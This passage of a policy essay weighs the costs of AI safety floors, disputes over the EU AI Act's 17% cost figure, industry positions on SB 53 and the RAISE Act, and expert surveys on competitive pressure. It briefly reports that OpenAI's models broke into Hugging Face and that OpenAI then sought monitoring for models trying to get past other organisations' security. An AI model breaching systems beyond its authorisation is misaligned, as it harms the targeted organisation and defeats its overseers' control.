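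The estimates mostly leave out the cost of changing what a developer does. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Delay is probably the largest of these costs. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late costs $38 million in sales, many times any of the paperwork estimates. Independent checking can be expensive too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). If a floor costs developers almost nothing, it may therefore be because the floor barely changes what they do.

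### The 17% figure

Opponents of AI regulation often cite much higher costs, in particular an extra 17% on AI spending or €400,000 for a single product. Both figures go back to a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, co-wrote for the European Commission. CEPS has objected to how others use them.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) applies the 17% cost estimate only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students, and only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, so the average across all AI spending would be at most about 1.7%. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had applied the full 17% to all AI investment and estimated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. Its €400,000 figure seems to come from adding €330,000, the highest price of a new quality management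 system, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, had already defended his figure by pointing out that a quality system costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Mueller has a point about new firms, which are the least likely to have a quality system already.

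CEPS's correction did little to stop the figures from spreading. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites both as a reason for companies to look for ways around the Act, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) presents the 17% as an industry estimate and uses it to argue against American state laws. Neither figure measures the cost of a floor for frontier developers.

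The same piece warns of a "compliance trap", in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This assumes that compliance already consumes 10% of the firm's revenue. *Why compliance costs of AI commercialization maybe holding start-ups back*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, describes PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company that spent an unbudgeted $300,000 a year on tests in China. China had no detailed testing standards, so the company had to devise its own plan. Its trouble came partly from vague rules, so clearer ones might have helped.

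A start-up with $650,000 a year could not afford a €330,000 quality system, but it also could not train a frontier model, and the strictest duties in the American laws don't apply to it. The US Chamber of Commerce overgeneralizes in a similar way when it uses Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination to argue against state AI rules in general. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, cites a forecast that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs because of the law, but that law regulates decisions about individuals and sets no safety floor for frontier models.

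### Who has supported floors, and when

Anthropic has moved towards stricter rules. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and in June 2026 it proposed a federal testing system, modelled on aviation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In October, the investor David Sacks said a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

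OpenAI has changed position more than once. It called for licences in 2023, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause. Under the blueprint, Congress would write the main duties of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

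In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Asking for a stricter state law can be consistent with wanting Congress to override state law, because if Congress copies California's law first, the stricter version could become the national one.

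Meta has mostly resisted. It refused to sign the European Code of Practice and has funded political committees that back state candidates who favour lighter AI rules.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the RAISE Act, and one industry group spent at least $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, according to AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*. When the fund said it would campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, in his run for Congress, Bores replied, "They don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever" (Newsio, *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, 2025).

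By Rinehart's highest estimate, $100 million would cover the first-year cost of complying with the RAISE Act for about 178 developers, but only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The cost of paperwork under this one law can't explain spending on that scale. The donors may expect stricter laws to follow, and the fund is also fighting other AI rules.

Start-up groups make the capture argument directly. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* argued that the RAISE Act would shift "the playing field in favor of large incumbents". Engine, which represents start-ups, urged Governor Hochul to veto the bill, according to its *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025). Both groups were objecting to an earlier version of the bill, and the final version exempts firms below the revenue threshold from its strictest duties. The App Association, one of the trade groups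 quoted by S&P Global, conceded that the full economic impact of state AI laws "remains uncertain".

### What a firm's support can tell us

Large firms' support for a law is only weak evidence that it protects them, although critics often infer protection from support. Suppose a large developer would back 80% of the safety floors that protect it and 50% of those that don't, because it also wants one national rule or a better reputation. Someone who gave a floor a 50% chance of protecting the developer should raise that to only 62% after learning that the developer backs it. Large firms also disagree with each other. Meta and OpenAI both have far more than $500 million in revenue, yet Meta opposed rules that OpenAI came to accept.

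The terms a company asks for are more informative than its support. OpenAI's blueprint specifies the override of state law in much more detail than the tests that would replace it, which is consistent with wanting a single national rule. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal system is ready. OpenAI said that the framework should avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan describes the required audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up enters the frontier tier, and notes that the blueprint doesn't specify where that point is or who pays.

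The August request is harder to interpret. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that OpenAI could absorb the cost of the new rules more easily than its competitors. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair a month after the break-in. A company that has just accepted costly delays also has an honest reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, which is the commitment argument from the models of AI developers. OpenAI could have had all three motives, because the same rule can raise rivals' costs and make their models safer. Whether the public benefits depends on what the rivals' spending on compliance achieves.

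Anthropic's proposal is better evidence of sincerity, since a government that can block releases could block Anthropic's. A company that only wanted protection from competition could ask for rules that restrict it less. Still, Anthropic may expect to pass any tests required for release more easily than its rivals, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would bring more of them under the law.

The sponsors of the RAISE Act argued in Gounardes (2025), *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, that developers who volunteered for the European Code had shown that such duties were workable. That is good evidence about the companies that signed, but little evidence about smaller ones. If a floor favoured large firms, we would also expect them to find it easy to meet.

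Capture can also make a floor too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reach the agenda. These are the impressions of a small group and don't measure how much influence companies have, but they suggest that the popular capture argument, in which incumbents want heavy rules, covers only part of the problem.

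Khan's analysis gives a more recent example, OpenAI's blueprint, which defines safety as protection against catastrophic risks. This definition leaves out fraud, privacy violations and lost jobs, the harms that create continuing costs for a company selling AI products. The federal evaluators would also develop their methods with the companies they evaluate. Khan considers the narrow definition defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient for developers.

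### What experts say about competitive pressure

The largest recent survey supports the worry about racing but provides little evidence about safety floors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

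One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new precautions (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). It tied for the highest average severity of all the risks.

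With mitigations, the figure dropped to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. This doesn't show that experts endorse safety floors, because the question described only "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI" by organisations and governments. One expert may have imagined a law and another a voluntary agreement. Saeri and colleagues kept the wording short on purpose and acknowledge this possibility. They also didn't ask which precautions would work.

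The experts' estimates are probably too high. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who study a danger tend to give higher estimates than forecasters with a good record. Worried experts may also be more likely to answer. Competitive dynamics ranked near the top among the specialists who rated it, but it was not among the top five when each member of the whole panel picked their three greatest concerns.

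Experts assigned high responsibility for addressing most risks both to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue from this for regulation, liability and compulsory insurance. Their argument is reasonable, but it is not a result of the survey.

An older survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), is closer to the question of minimum standards. Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and 51 experts responded. About 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and accept outside audits. But the statements were about good practice, so an expert could want every developer audited and still doubt that a law would achieve this without driving work elsewhere.
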